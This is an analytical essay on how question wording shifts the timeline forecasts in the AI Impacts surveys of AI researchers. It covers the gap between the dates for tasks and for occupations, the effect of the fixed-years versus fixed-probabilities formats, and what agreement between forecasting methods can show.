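# Framing effects in expert AI surveys and what agreement between forecasting methods can show

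## The surveys, the questions and the argument from agreement

Surveys of AI researchers are among the most quoted sources for claims about when machines will match people at work. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) combined their replies into two main forecasts. The first was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The second was a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. The 69-year gap is puzzling because a job seems to consist of tasks.

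The dates also changed depending on whether researchers had to give a year or a probability. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the wording or format of a question changes the answers while its subject stays the same. Forecasters also date human-level AI using methods that don't involve surveying researchers, and when their dates land near the survey's, readers often take that as a reason to trust both. The strength of that reason depends on how firm the survey's own date is.

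### From answers to a date

A forecast of this kind is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then, so it never falls. The forecast's "50% date" is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, and its "years ahead" is the time from the day of the forecast to that year.

Suppose that in 2020 two researchers, Ada and Ben, forecast the same invention. Ada gives it a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 55, so her 50% date is 2035. Ben gives it 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 70% within 40. He gives no 50% date, so it has to be estimated, and a straight line between his last two points crosses 50% after 30 years, in 2050. One way to combine the two forecasts is to average their probabilities year by year. After 25 years, straight lines between their points put Ada at 60% and Ben at 40%, so the pooled forecast reaches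 50% in 2045, a date neither of them gave.

The survey's analysts did much the same with far more answers, and used smooth curves instead of straight lines. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's answers and merging the curves both require judgement.

Stating forecasts as years ahead is useful because forecasts made in different years have different starting points. Between 2016 and 2022, the survey's 50% date for the task milestone moved only from 2061 to 2060, but the expected wait fell from about 45 years to under 40.

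### Two milestones and two formats

The task milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues defined for respondents as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation milestone is full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable once machines could do it without human help "better and more cheaply than human workers".

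Both definitions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and both exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. So neither date is a forecast of mass unemployment. Shops could keep human staff for decades after both milestones were reached.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys and gives the gap between the two dates as its example. But it describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than the survey's definition of doing every task better and more cheaply. A reader could reasonably conclude from this description that the two dates differ because one milestone is so much easier, which the survey's actual wording does not support,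 or at least not in so simple a form.

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also presented the two milestones in different contexts. Respondents who got the HLMI question were asked it directly and told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Those who got the FAOL question first forecast the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and forecast that as well. They were asked about FAOL after this, without being told to assume undisturbed science.

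Each milestone came in two formats. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities question on HLMI read "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?", then the same for 50% and 90%, and answered each in years. Respondents given the fixed-years question read "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?", then the same for 20 and 40 years, and answered each with a percentage. Both formats give three points on a curve of probability over time. If a researcher had a settled view of the whole curve, the two formats would sample it at different places, and it shouldn't matter which one they received.

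Only people who get the fixed-probabilities question state their 50% date directly. For the others, analysts have to read it off a fitted curve, as with Ben. The fixed-years question also has different last horizons for FAOL (50 years) and HLMI (40 years). Grace and colleagues explain that this difference entered an earlier round by mistake and that they kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

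### The four rounds

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. The first round, in 2016, went to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and its results appeared in Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The second round repeated almost all of the first round's questions, according to AI Impacts' results page for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The organisers contacted only a random half of the eligible authors because they were sharing the collected addresses with another survey.

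For 2023 the organisers added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and kept the questions nearly identical (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The fourth round went out in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026). The figures below for that round come from a Hungarian news report on the paper, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

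| Round | Who received an invitation | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | Somewhat above the 2023 rate |
| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | The 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | The 2023 authors at the same six venues | 2,052 (1,580 in the analysis) | 10% |

The last two response rates may not have the same base. In 2023 the organisers wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and they divided the replies by the 18,459 that worked. Dividing by all the addresses would give a rate of about 14%. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations in 2024, and says the authors then dropped people they had invited in error, which left 1,580.

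Low response rates raise the worry that people with unusual views about AI were keener to answer. To counter this, the organisers of the 2023 survey described the topic vaguely in the invitation and paid respondents $50 each, after a pilot in which payment clearly raised the response rate. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have produced the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods does report some imbalance. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a balanced sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

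Widening the survey from two venues to six seems harmless, since the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held views very similar to those of the full sample. But the survey may increasingly miss researchers at the frontier AI companies. Portfolio reports the survey authors' view that these researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws.

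### Why chance decides who reads what

Without random assignment, it is very hard to separate the effect of wording from other differences between surveys. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They also used fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, but they asked for a calendar year, whereas AI Impacts asks for a number of years. Their respondents' median 50% date was 2040, about two decades earlier than the 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 round. The wording may account for some of that gap, but the surveys also differed in their respondents, definitions of the milestone and ways of combining the answers, and they were three or four years apart.

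Each round of the AI Impacts survey randomly assigns respondents to different versions of the questions. In 2023, each respondent had an equal chance of getting either format and kept it throughout to avoid confusion. Respondents got either the HLMI question or the block of occupation questions, and the survey collected 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Optimists, professors, roboticists and people who had just read an alarming newspaper article were all as likely to get one format as the other. Such differences nearly cancel out in groups of several hundred, so if the groups' answers still differ widely, the cause must be something in what they read.

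The low response rate does little to weaken the inference that wording matters. If the people who reply are unusually hopeful about AI, both groups will give dates that are too early, so the comparison between them is much less affected, though the bias is a serious problem for estimating the true date or even the field's average opinion.

Losses after the assignment are a more direct threat, since more people might quit or make mistakes in one version than in the other. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey. The analysts also excluded answers that were incomplete or made no sense, such as those in which the probability of an event fell over time. By Grace and colleagues' counts, these were at most 8% of the answers about milestones. Uneven losses on that scale could shift a date somewhat, but they seem unlikely to double a waiting time, as the change of format roughly did for HLMI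 in 2023 (17 years ahead with fixed probabilities, 34 with fixed years).

Random assignment cannot identify which feature of a question made the difference. This hardly matters for the two formats, because the milestone, its definition and the assumption about science are the same in both, so the result is a framing effect in the strict sense. HLMI and FAOL, however, differ in their definitions, the questions that came before them and the assumption about science. Random assignment shows that the 69-year gap comes from the two sets of questions rather than from differences between the groups who answered them. It does not show whether respondents answered inconsistently about the same event or sensibly treated HLMI and FAOL as different events, and Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

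The experiment is also limited because no respondent answered in both formats. It shows that groups of similar researchers give different dates on average, but not how many individuals would have contradicted themselves.

### The argument from agreement

A survey is one forecasting method among several. Some forecasters use compute models, which estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, often by comparison with the brain, and when developers could afford it. Others use base rates, meaning how often research programmes with comparably ambitious goals have succeeded in a given year. Trend extrapolation continues a measured series, such as test scores or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, until it reaches a human level. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers post probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Organisers of expert panels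 recruit a fixed group and question it repeatedly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) answer the same questions.

The argument from agreement treats these methods as witnesses to one fact:

1. Different forecasting methods, the survey of researchers among them, give similar dates for human-level AI.
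2. If that date were badly wrong, the methods would be unlikely to give similar dates.
3. So the date is probably about right.

The second premise depends on the methods having different ways of going wrong. A compute model can fail because its builder misjudged how much computation the brain does, and a survey can fail because researchers are too impressed by last year's products. Those two mistakes have no obvious reason to produce the same year, so if both methods do produce it, the more likely explanation is that neither is far off. Corroboration is the support a claim gains when a second source with different weaknesses reaches the same conclusion.

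The wording results cast doubt on the first premise, which depends on the survey giving a single date. In 2023 it gave 2047 for respondents asked about HLMI and 2116 for those asked about FAOL. Grace and colleagues compared these dates with other judgement-based forecasts, from Metaculus and from groups of experts, and found that the HLMI date was similar to the others and the FAOL date was later than all of them. The premise is therefore true only for the respondents who were asked about HLMI.

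A defender can answer that the HLMI date is the right one to compare, because the other methods forecast something closer to HLMI than to FAOL. This may well be correct, but the two formats still give dates 17 years apart for HLMI itself. Picking the survey date nearest to the other methods' dates would weaken the second premise, because among several survey dates spread over most of a century, one will probably fall close to another method's date even if all of them are wrong.

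## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

In 2023, the question format changed the pooled HLMI date by 17 years. The date was about 2040 when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and about 2057 when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The usually quoted date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

A gap of that size could be mistaken for a trend. The pooled HLMI date has never moved by more than 13 years from one round to the next, so comparing a fixed-years survey with a later fixed-probabilities survey could show a bigger change than any between the actual rounds, even if no researcher had changed their mind. Comparisons between survey projects, such as Müller and Bostrom's and the 2016 round, have the same problem.

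The move towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 seems to be real, though. Grace and colleagues note that even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years of the whole 2022 sample. They also compared only the people in each round who had answered with fixed probabilities, to hold the format constant. The expected wait for HLMI had still fallen, by an amount that chance would produce about once in 10,000 tries. Sensitivity to format makes the dates themselves doubtful, but changes between rounds are more reliable as long as the organisers keep the questions and the mix of formats the same. AI Impacts has kept both formats in every round since the first rounds showed that format mattered.

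The fixed-years format also gave systematically later dates in 2016 and 2022. Each round assigned its respondents to formats anew, so a fluke is very unlikely. It is harder to say whether the effect has shrunk, because its direction doesn't indicate its size. The 2024 round's headline result, which Portfolio gives as an HLMI date of 2042, doesn't settle this either, because a single date can move earlier whether the gap between the two formats narrows, widens or stays the same.

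Whether the gap has shrunk also depends on whether it is measured in years or as a ratio. If a later round gave 12 years with fixed probabilities and 24 with fixed years, the gap would have fallen from 17 years to 12, but the wait would still be twice as long with fixed years. As researchers come to expect HLMI sooner, the gap in years will probably narrow even if they remain just as sensitive to the format, so the ratio is the better measure.

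### The raw answers on HLMI

The gap also appears in respondents' raw answers, so the curves that analysts later fitted to get the pooled dates can't have produced all of it. Adamczewski lists the 2023 answers. With fixed probabilities, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. With fixed years, the median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

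Medians are more sensible than means here because a few respondents gave such large numbers that the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years.

| Years from 2023 | Chance of HLMI, fixed-probabilities group | Chance of HLMI, fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | no question |
| 10 | about 23%, by interpolation | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77%, by interpolation | 50% |
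| 50 | 90% | no question |

The interpolated figures come from straight lines between the neighbouring medians, as with Ada and Ben. No interpolation is needed at 20 years because both groups supply a figure directly. The chance of HLMI by then is 50% going by one group's median and 30% going by the other's. A curve can have only one height at 20 years, so no single curve passes through all six points.

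The conflict is weaker at the other horizons, where a curve could fit both groups' answers by staying at 10% from year 5 to year 10 and at 50% from year 20 to year 40. But it would be strange to believe that two decades of further research would add nothing to the chance of success.

The median year from one group can be fairly compared with the median probability from the other. Averaging years and averaging probabilities generally give different curves, even for the same people, but Adamczewski notes that medians don't have this problem. If every researcher has a settled curve and the median 50% date is 20 years away, then half of the researchers' curves reach 50% within 20 years and the other half reach it later. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the first half must answer 50% or more and the second half must answer less, so the median answer has to be about 50%. In the actual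 fixed-years group, the median answer was 30%.

The median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 5 years away in one format and 10 in the other, and for a 50% chance it was 20 and 40 years away, respectively. Someone who wants to be ready before the chance reaches 10% would therefore have a deadline of 2028 or 2033, depending on the format. Both waits double, as the pooled one does. The exact doubling is probably luck, since people like to answer such questions in round numbers. Still, the difference between formats looks more like a proportional increase in the wait than a fixed number of extra years.

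The effect on FAOL is in the same direction but is harder to measure. With fixed probabilities, the median answers were 40 years for a 10% chance, 70 for 50% and 100 for 90%. With fixed years, they were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A straight line between the first group's medians gives about 23% at 50 years, more than twice the second group's figure. All six points could still lie on one curve if it stayed at 10% from year 40 to year 50 and then rose steeply. The fixed-years question stops at 50 years, when the median answer is only 10%, so that group's date for a 50% chance depends heavily on how the analysts extend the curve.

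Researchers also disagree widely within each format. In the fixed-probability format, the middle 70% of answers for an even chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years. In the fixed-years format, the middle 70% of answers for the chance of HLMI within 40 years ran from 10% to 95%. These differences between people are much larger than the difference between formats, but they affect the survey's date less because they largely cancel out in a big sample. This is why the 95% confidence interval around the pooled forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. The format shifts a whole group's answers in one direction, and collecting ten times as many replies would not remove that shift. The interval around 2047 can therefore be narrow even if the wording causes a large error.

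### Retail salespeople and other narrower milestones

The effect is not peculiar to HLMI, which is remote and hard to picture. It is at least as striking for the familiar job of a retail salesperson. Adamczewski compares the 2023 answers about when machines could do that job. In the fixed-years group, the median answer for 2043 was a 50% chance. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year as their 50% date, so the same forecast would have been distinctly sceptical there.

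The gap is still there thirty years later. The median answer in the fixed-years group was 90% for 2073, while at least 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 90% point before then. Reluctance to give high numbers can't fully explain the gap, because more than a quarter of the fixed-years group answered 100% for 2073.

Grace and colleagues report that asking about fixed years systematically produces later dates. Every timing question in the survey came in both formats. In 2023 these questions covered the occupations, the two large milestones and 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners would take for a famous singer's. The direction of the effect they report is consistent, but its size in years almost certainly varies between questions. The pooled forecasts gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, which leaves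 much less room for a gap like the one on HLMI.

The gap is also harder to measure for tasks that researchers expect soon. The first horizon in the fixed-years question is usually 10 years. If a respondent thinks a task will probably be feasible in four years, all three answers concern years after the 50% date, so that date has to be estimated from the fitted curve. Each task also received only about 250 forecasts, or roughly 125 in each format. The gap in years for any one narrow task may therefore be mostly noise and curve-fitting, and the consistent direction of the gap across many tasks is more informative.

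Researchers don't respond to every change of wording. In 2023 the organisers asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave examples of such research. Showing half of the respondents an additional example, about bias in AI systems, made no difference to the results. The answers to the timing questions therefore don't show that respondents were answering at random.

### One format per person

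Each respondent kept one format throughout, so the milestones are not separate tests of the effect. If the fixed-years group contained more sceptics by chance, all of its dates would be later. This is very unlikely to explain a doubling of the predicted wait, because each group had well over a thousand people. Still, the earlier rounds, which had their own random groups, are better confirmation than another dozen tasks in 2023 would have been.

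Respondents might also carry a way of answering from one question to the next. Before they reached the FAOL question, they had already forecast five occupations in the same format. An experiment that switched the format halfway for some respondents could show whether this matters.

Showing each person only one format avoids confusion and also keeps the conflict between formats visible in the data. A researcher who had just said that HLMI would have an even chance of arriving within 20 years, and was then asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, would probably notice the connection and answer 50%. The conflict would disappear from the data, but the format would still influence people who saw only one version, as most people who answer a forecasting question do.

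Because each researcher answered in only one format, the survey cannot show that any individual was inconsistent, but the group figures do give a minimum for how many would have contradicted themselves. In the retail example, about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier, which leaves about 15% who put it later. In the fixed-years group, the middle half of the answers for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%, so about a quarter gave 30% or less. Anyone with a settled probability curve who gives 30% or less for 2043 must have a 50% date after 2043. If the groups are alike, as random assignment makes likely, only about 15% of researchers can have such a curve. The rest of that quarter, about a tenth of all the researchers, would have given incompatible answers in the two formats. The true share could be much higher, because a tenth is only the smallest share consistent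 with these percentages.

It may be too harsh to call them inconsistent. One of several possible psychological explanations is that a researcher who has never thought about automating shops has no forecast in mind and builds one on the spot from the numbers in the question. If so, the two formats lead people to make different forecasts rather than distorting one they already had.

Random assignment also cannot show which format gives the more accurate date. Neither format is a neutral baseline, so the true figure could be near 17 years, near 34, between them or outside that range. Only milestones whose dates have already passed can provide a direct test.

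In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extrapolating each person's rate of progress gave a median of 19 years until the area reached human level. This is close to the fixed-probabilities date for HLMI, so it appears to favour that framing over the other.

This only weakly supports that format. The projection concerns one area at a time, whereas HLMI requires machines to do every task, so HLMI should come later than human-level performance in a typical area. The projection also assumes steady progress, but 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Allowing for acceleration would make the projected date earlier. These two corrections have opposite effects,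 and there is no good way to tell from the survey which is larger.

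## Asking about tasks or asking about occupations

In 2023, changing the question format roughly doubled the predicted wait for HLMI. Asking about occupations instead of tasks almost quadrupled the predicted wait, from 24 years to 93. This larger effect is harder to interpret, because respondents may have had good reasons to expect the two milestones at different times.

### The dates in four rounds

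| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

Both waits in the last column start from the year of the survey round. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, which adds that the survey's authors still don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and questions may explain part of it.

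Portfolio also gives the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, a year earlier than in the table. Grace (2022) first announced the same date, 37 years away, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The difference is probably due to rounding, since slightly more than 37 years from the summer of 2022 is around the start of 2060. In the same announcement, Grace conceded that the headline date was biased because it left out the answers on FAOL, which she called "conceptually similar" and which had produced much later dates in 2016.

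The gap has almost halved in years since 2022, but it has grown slightly as a ratio in every round. The number of years between the two milestones has shrunk as both dates have moved closer to the present, so there is little sign that researchers have started to treat the milestones more alike.

The FAOL date is also much less stable than the HLMI date. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date moved one year earlier, and in the next fourteen months the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. The second move was probably more than noise. When Grace and colleagues compared only the people who had answered with fixed probabilities, they found a change that would occur by chance about once in 190 tries. Still, a date that can move that far in fourteen months is a poor guide to timing.

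### Why the dates are in the wrong order

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Once HLMI arrives, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That includes all the tasks in a surgeon's work, such as examining patients, planning operations, cutting and stitching, and all the tasks in every other occupation.

HLMI would guarantee FAOL, so anyone with consistent views should think FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by 2047, or by any other year. Their 50% date for FAOL should therefore be the same or earlier. Averaging many people's probabilities for each year preserves this order, and random assignment makes the two groups of respondents alike, so the pooled dates should follow it too. In all four rounds, the pooled date for FAOL was instead more than half a century later than the one for HLMI.

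The exact wording of the definitions makes this more surprising. HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" every task, whereas FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, which is, if anything, easier. The FAOL definition even refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines would carry out. Grace and colleagues conclude more cautiously that reaching HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, but even this weaker claim is hard to reconcile with a 69-year gap between the two forecasts.

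The order is also wrong for some single occupations. In 2023, the pooled dates for surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the date for HLMI. The AI researcher date is more informative because this is the respondents' own job, so they can't have misjudged it for lack of knowledge about what the work involves. The difficulty of automating all occupations, including the most obscure, can't explain the late date either, because the question covers only one occupation.

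Researchers don't always give distant dates when asked about occupations, though. Most of the fixed-probabilities group thought machines would probably be able to do a retail salesperson's job within 20 years. Any explanation of the gap therefore has to allow for the distinctions researchers make between jobs.

The task forecasts have a similar problem. One of the survey's 39 narrow tasks was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. Its pooled date was later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task. This may be defensible, because nobody knows whether people can solve the remaining problems, and HLMI only requires machines to outdo human workers. Also, each respondent forecast only four of the 39 tasks, so most people who gave a date for HLMI weren't asked about this problem.

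Even so, respondents don't seem to date HLMI by finding the hardest task and estimating when machines will manage it. The changes since 2016 also suggest this. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 round, 15 had later forecasts, yet the forecast for HLMI had moved earlier. The two results are compatible, since HLMI depends on the slowest task, which may not be among those 18. But a respondent who thought of HLMI as a long list of tasks would probably have been more cautious about it after seeing the forecasts for many of them move later.

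### All four versions of the question

The pooled FAOL date depends heavily on curve-fitting, so the median raw answers that Adamczewski lists for 2023 are a useful check on the gap.

| Question | Median answers | Chance by 2043 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 50% | 2043 |
| HLMI, fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 | 30% | 2063 |
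| FAOL, fixed probabilities | 40 years for 10%, 70 for 50%, 100 for 90% | 10% at most | 2093 |
| FAOL, fixed years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 | 2% | after 2073 |

The gap between the task and occupation questions appears in respondents' own answers, without any curve fitting. In the fixed-years format, the chance by 2043 falls from 30% for tasks to 2% for occupations. In the fixed-probabilities format, the 50% date differs by half a century between the two questions. The exact size of the gap in the pooled forecast is less certain.

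The two changes of wording also reinforce each other. Researchers who read the first version and those who read the last are meant to be forecasting nearly the same thing, but a typical answer for 2043 is 50% in one group and 2% in the other.

The FAOL answers also look like rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 round, the median waits for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 50, 100 and 200 years. By 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100 years. The 10% date had hardly moved, from 2066 to 2063, while the 90% date had moved 93 years earlier. Respondents probably have little basis for choosing between one century and two, and the round numbers suggest that many of them meant roughly that they couldn't picture a future in which FAOL happens.

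### Checking the explanations against the questionnaire

One possible explanation for the later FAOL dates is that the FAOL question lacks the instruction to assume undisturbed science. Researchers who expect wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research could give later dates for FAOL without contradicting themselves, because their answers to that question can take those possibilities into account.

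The missing instruction could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought a major disruption to science was very likely. If we treat the fixed-years medians as the views of one typical researcher, that researcher gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, assuming science goes undisturbed. If HLMI guarantees FAOL, the researcher's chance of FAOL within 20 years must be at least 30% multiplied by the chance of undisturbed science. For the result to be as low as 2%, the chance of undisturbed science could be no higher than about 7%, so the researcher would have to be at least about 93% sure of a major disruption within two decades. Few people in any field are that pessimistic, so the missing instruction explains at most a small part of the gap.

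The preceding questions are a more plausible explanation. Listing the parts of an event can by itself change how probable people think it is, and the people who got the FAOL question had just forecast the automation of five occupations, including one they had picked as among the last to be automated.

If this is what happened, the HLMI answers may be the distorted ones. All occupations are automatable only when the last one is, so thinking about the last one is the right way to answer the FAOL question. The HLMI question didn't prompt respondents to look for the hardest task, and they may have overlooked it. If they did, the HLMI date is too early, and a better questionnaire would move it later.

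But the order of the questions can't be the whole explanation. Respondents forecast when the job of AI researcher would be automated before they were asked to think of the last occupation, and that date was already later than the one for HLMI. The examples of truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson would not obviously make someone pessimistic about automating research.

Another possibility is that some respondents thought about adoption instead of feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a kind of machine. Both definitions specified feasibility, but people skim definitions. If so, the typical respondent thinks that machines could do every job by mid-century but that employers will keep hiring humans for decades afterward because of law, habit or customers' preferences.

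This may have added some years to the FAOL date. It explains the dates for single occupations less well. Adoption in shops could clearly lag far behind feasibility, yet retail salesperson got one of the nearer dates. The AI researcher question doesn't contain the phrase "full automation of labor", so that phrase can't have pushed its date past HLMI's.

Respondents may also have thought of "tasks" as mental work and "occupations" as including physical work. The gap would then reflect how long they expect robotics to lag behind software. This could help explain the late date for surgeons, but it fits AI researchers less well because they mostly work at a keyboard. The survey's own list of tasks also included folding laundry, assembling LEGO and installing the wiring in a house, so anyone who saw those items would have known that a task can be physical.

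The word "task" may also suggest something small. People use it for writing a report but not for a career. The survey's narrow tasks would strengthen this impression for anyone who saw them before the HLMI question, since most of them have a clear beginning, end and test of success. Respondents expected one of them, labeled "ML paper" in the results, to be feasible sooner than the occupation of AI researcher. Different standards may explain part of that gap, because a narrow task counts as feasible once a leading lab could implement it within a year, even if the machine costs more than a person. But the questions about HLMI and the occupations both use the phrase "better and more cheaply than human workers", so different standards can't explain why respondents expected AI researcher to be automated later than HLMI.

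This is the only explanation so far that accounts for the AI researcher result without extra assumptions. It also turns easily into the claim that the respondents were forecasting two different events.

### The case for two different events

A job involves more than the tasks listed in its advertisement. Someone has to notice what needs doing, divide it into tasks, decide which ones matter this week, and take responsibility when two of them conflict. A machine could beat people at every task it is given and still be unable to hold the job, because a human would have to keep assigning the tasks.

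Small errors widen the gap between performing tasks and performing a whole occupation. Suppose a project has 100 steps that must all come out right, and a machine gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing the project without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A person who gets only 98% of the steps right but notices and repairs most of the mistakes will finish far more projects, despite being worse at each step. A researcher who has watched systems do well on short tests and badly on long projects could reasonably expect decades to pass between the automation of tasks and the automation of occupations.

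"All" is also a demanding word. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about what share of the tasks that humans are paid to do could be automated. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of them, and expected an even chance of 90% within 25 years and of 99% within 50. The step from 90% to 99% was therefore expected to take as long as the step from 21.5% to 90%. If the last few percent are this slow, two people who differ only in how strictly they read "every" could give dates decades apart.

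The people who answered on FAOL had good reason to read it strictly, because they had just named one of the last occupations to be automated. Those who answered on HLMI may well have read "every task" as "nearly every task". A survey from late 2019 gives some support for this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the survey defined its milestone as machines doing "every or almost every task" that humans can do, and that the pooled answer was a 50% chance by 2060. The AI Impacts rounds before and after it used the wording "every task" and got 2061 and 2060. If people had been taking "every" literally, adding "almost" should have made the date much earlier, but it seems to have made no difference. These were separate surveys with somewhat different definitions, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment, but the result is what one would expect if respondents had been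 supplying the "almost" themselves.

On this view, the researchers' answers were consistent, because they gave an earlier date for a lesser achievement and a later date for a greater one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* would then be wrong to count the gap as a framing effect.

Read literally, the definition of HLMI covers noticing mistakes and deciding what to do next, so HLMI has not arrived if machines are worse than people at either. But the AI researcher result suggests that many of the roughly 1,700 respondents had something narrower in mind when they read the definition.

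The different-events reading makes the respondents' answers consistent, but it changes what the 2047 date means. If they were thinking of separate, well-specified pieces of work, or of nearly all tasks, then 2047 is their date for something less than machines doing *everything* better and more cheaply than people, and anyone who quotes it with the official definition overstates their forecast. This problem is smaller for FAOL, because "all occupations" leaves less room for a modest reading. But that is no reason to adopt 2116 instead, because that date has jumped so far between rounds and depends so heavily on extrapolated curves.

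Respondents may also have read FAOL in different ways. In the 2023 pooled forecast, the chance of FAOL reached 10% by 2037, only ten years after the chance of HLMI did. Yet the median respondent didn't expect a 10% chance of FAOL until 2063 at the earliest. So a minority must have given FAOL a high enough chance in the near future to raise the average. They may have treated it as equivalent to HLMI, or they may simply have been optimistic about AI.

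### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In the current survey, the definition, the preceding questions and the assumption about science always change together. The organisers could randomise each one separately, which would give eight versions of the question. With 1,580 respondents, the number in the analysis of the 2024 round, almost 200 people would see each version, and the comparison for each feature would have about 790 people on each side.

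If the assumption about science matters, adding it to the FAOL question will make FAOL forecasts earlier. If the preceding questions matter, asking about occupations first will make HLMI forecasts later, and leaving those questions out will make FAOL forecasts earlier. If the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts stays the same in all these versions, the definitions must be causing it.

In that case the organisers would still need to find out how respondents understand the definitions. They could tell some respondents that a task may be as large as running a hospital ward for a year, and tell others that FAOL can be complete while every employer still hires humans. If the first addition changed the answers a lot, it would mean respondents had been picturing small tasks, and if the second did, it would mean they had been thinking of adoption.

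The most direct test is to ask a follow-up question after the main forecast, so that it can't influence that forecast: "Suppose that machines have just reached HLMI. How likely is it that they can already do every occupation?" Anyone who thinks of an occupation as a bundle of tasks should answer 100%. A respondent who answers 20%, even after rereading both definitions, sees HLMI and FAOL as separate events. If a respondent answers 100% but earlier gave FAOL a much lower chance than they would have given HLMI, the wording swayed their forecast.

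Some of this can be tested without a new survey, because Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers. Each person in the FAOL group estimated when an occupation they expected to be among the last would be automated, and then when all occupations would be. The two dates should nearly coincide. If many people put FAOL decades after their own candidate for the last job, they were probably counting something that the definition leaves out, such as the time employers take to switch. In the HLMI group, each person forecast four narrow tasks assigned at random. If people who got easy tasks before the HLMI question gave earlier dates for HLMI than people who got hard ones, the examples were shaping their idea of what "every task" includes.

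## Laboratory studies of question format

Nobody knows when HLMI will arrive, so the AI survey can't show which of its formats comes closer to the truth. Psychologists who study judgement avoid this problem by asking about quantities they can look up, such as the population of Burma. In several of their experiments, people did better when the question supplied a value and asked for a probability, as the fixed-years format does. This mildly supports the later dates that format produced in the AI survey. The experiments also suggest reasons why answers change with the wording, though some of these would shift the AI dates in the opposite direction from the one the survey found.

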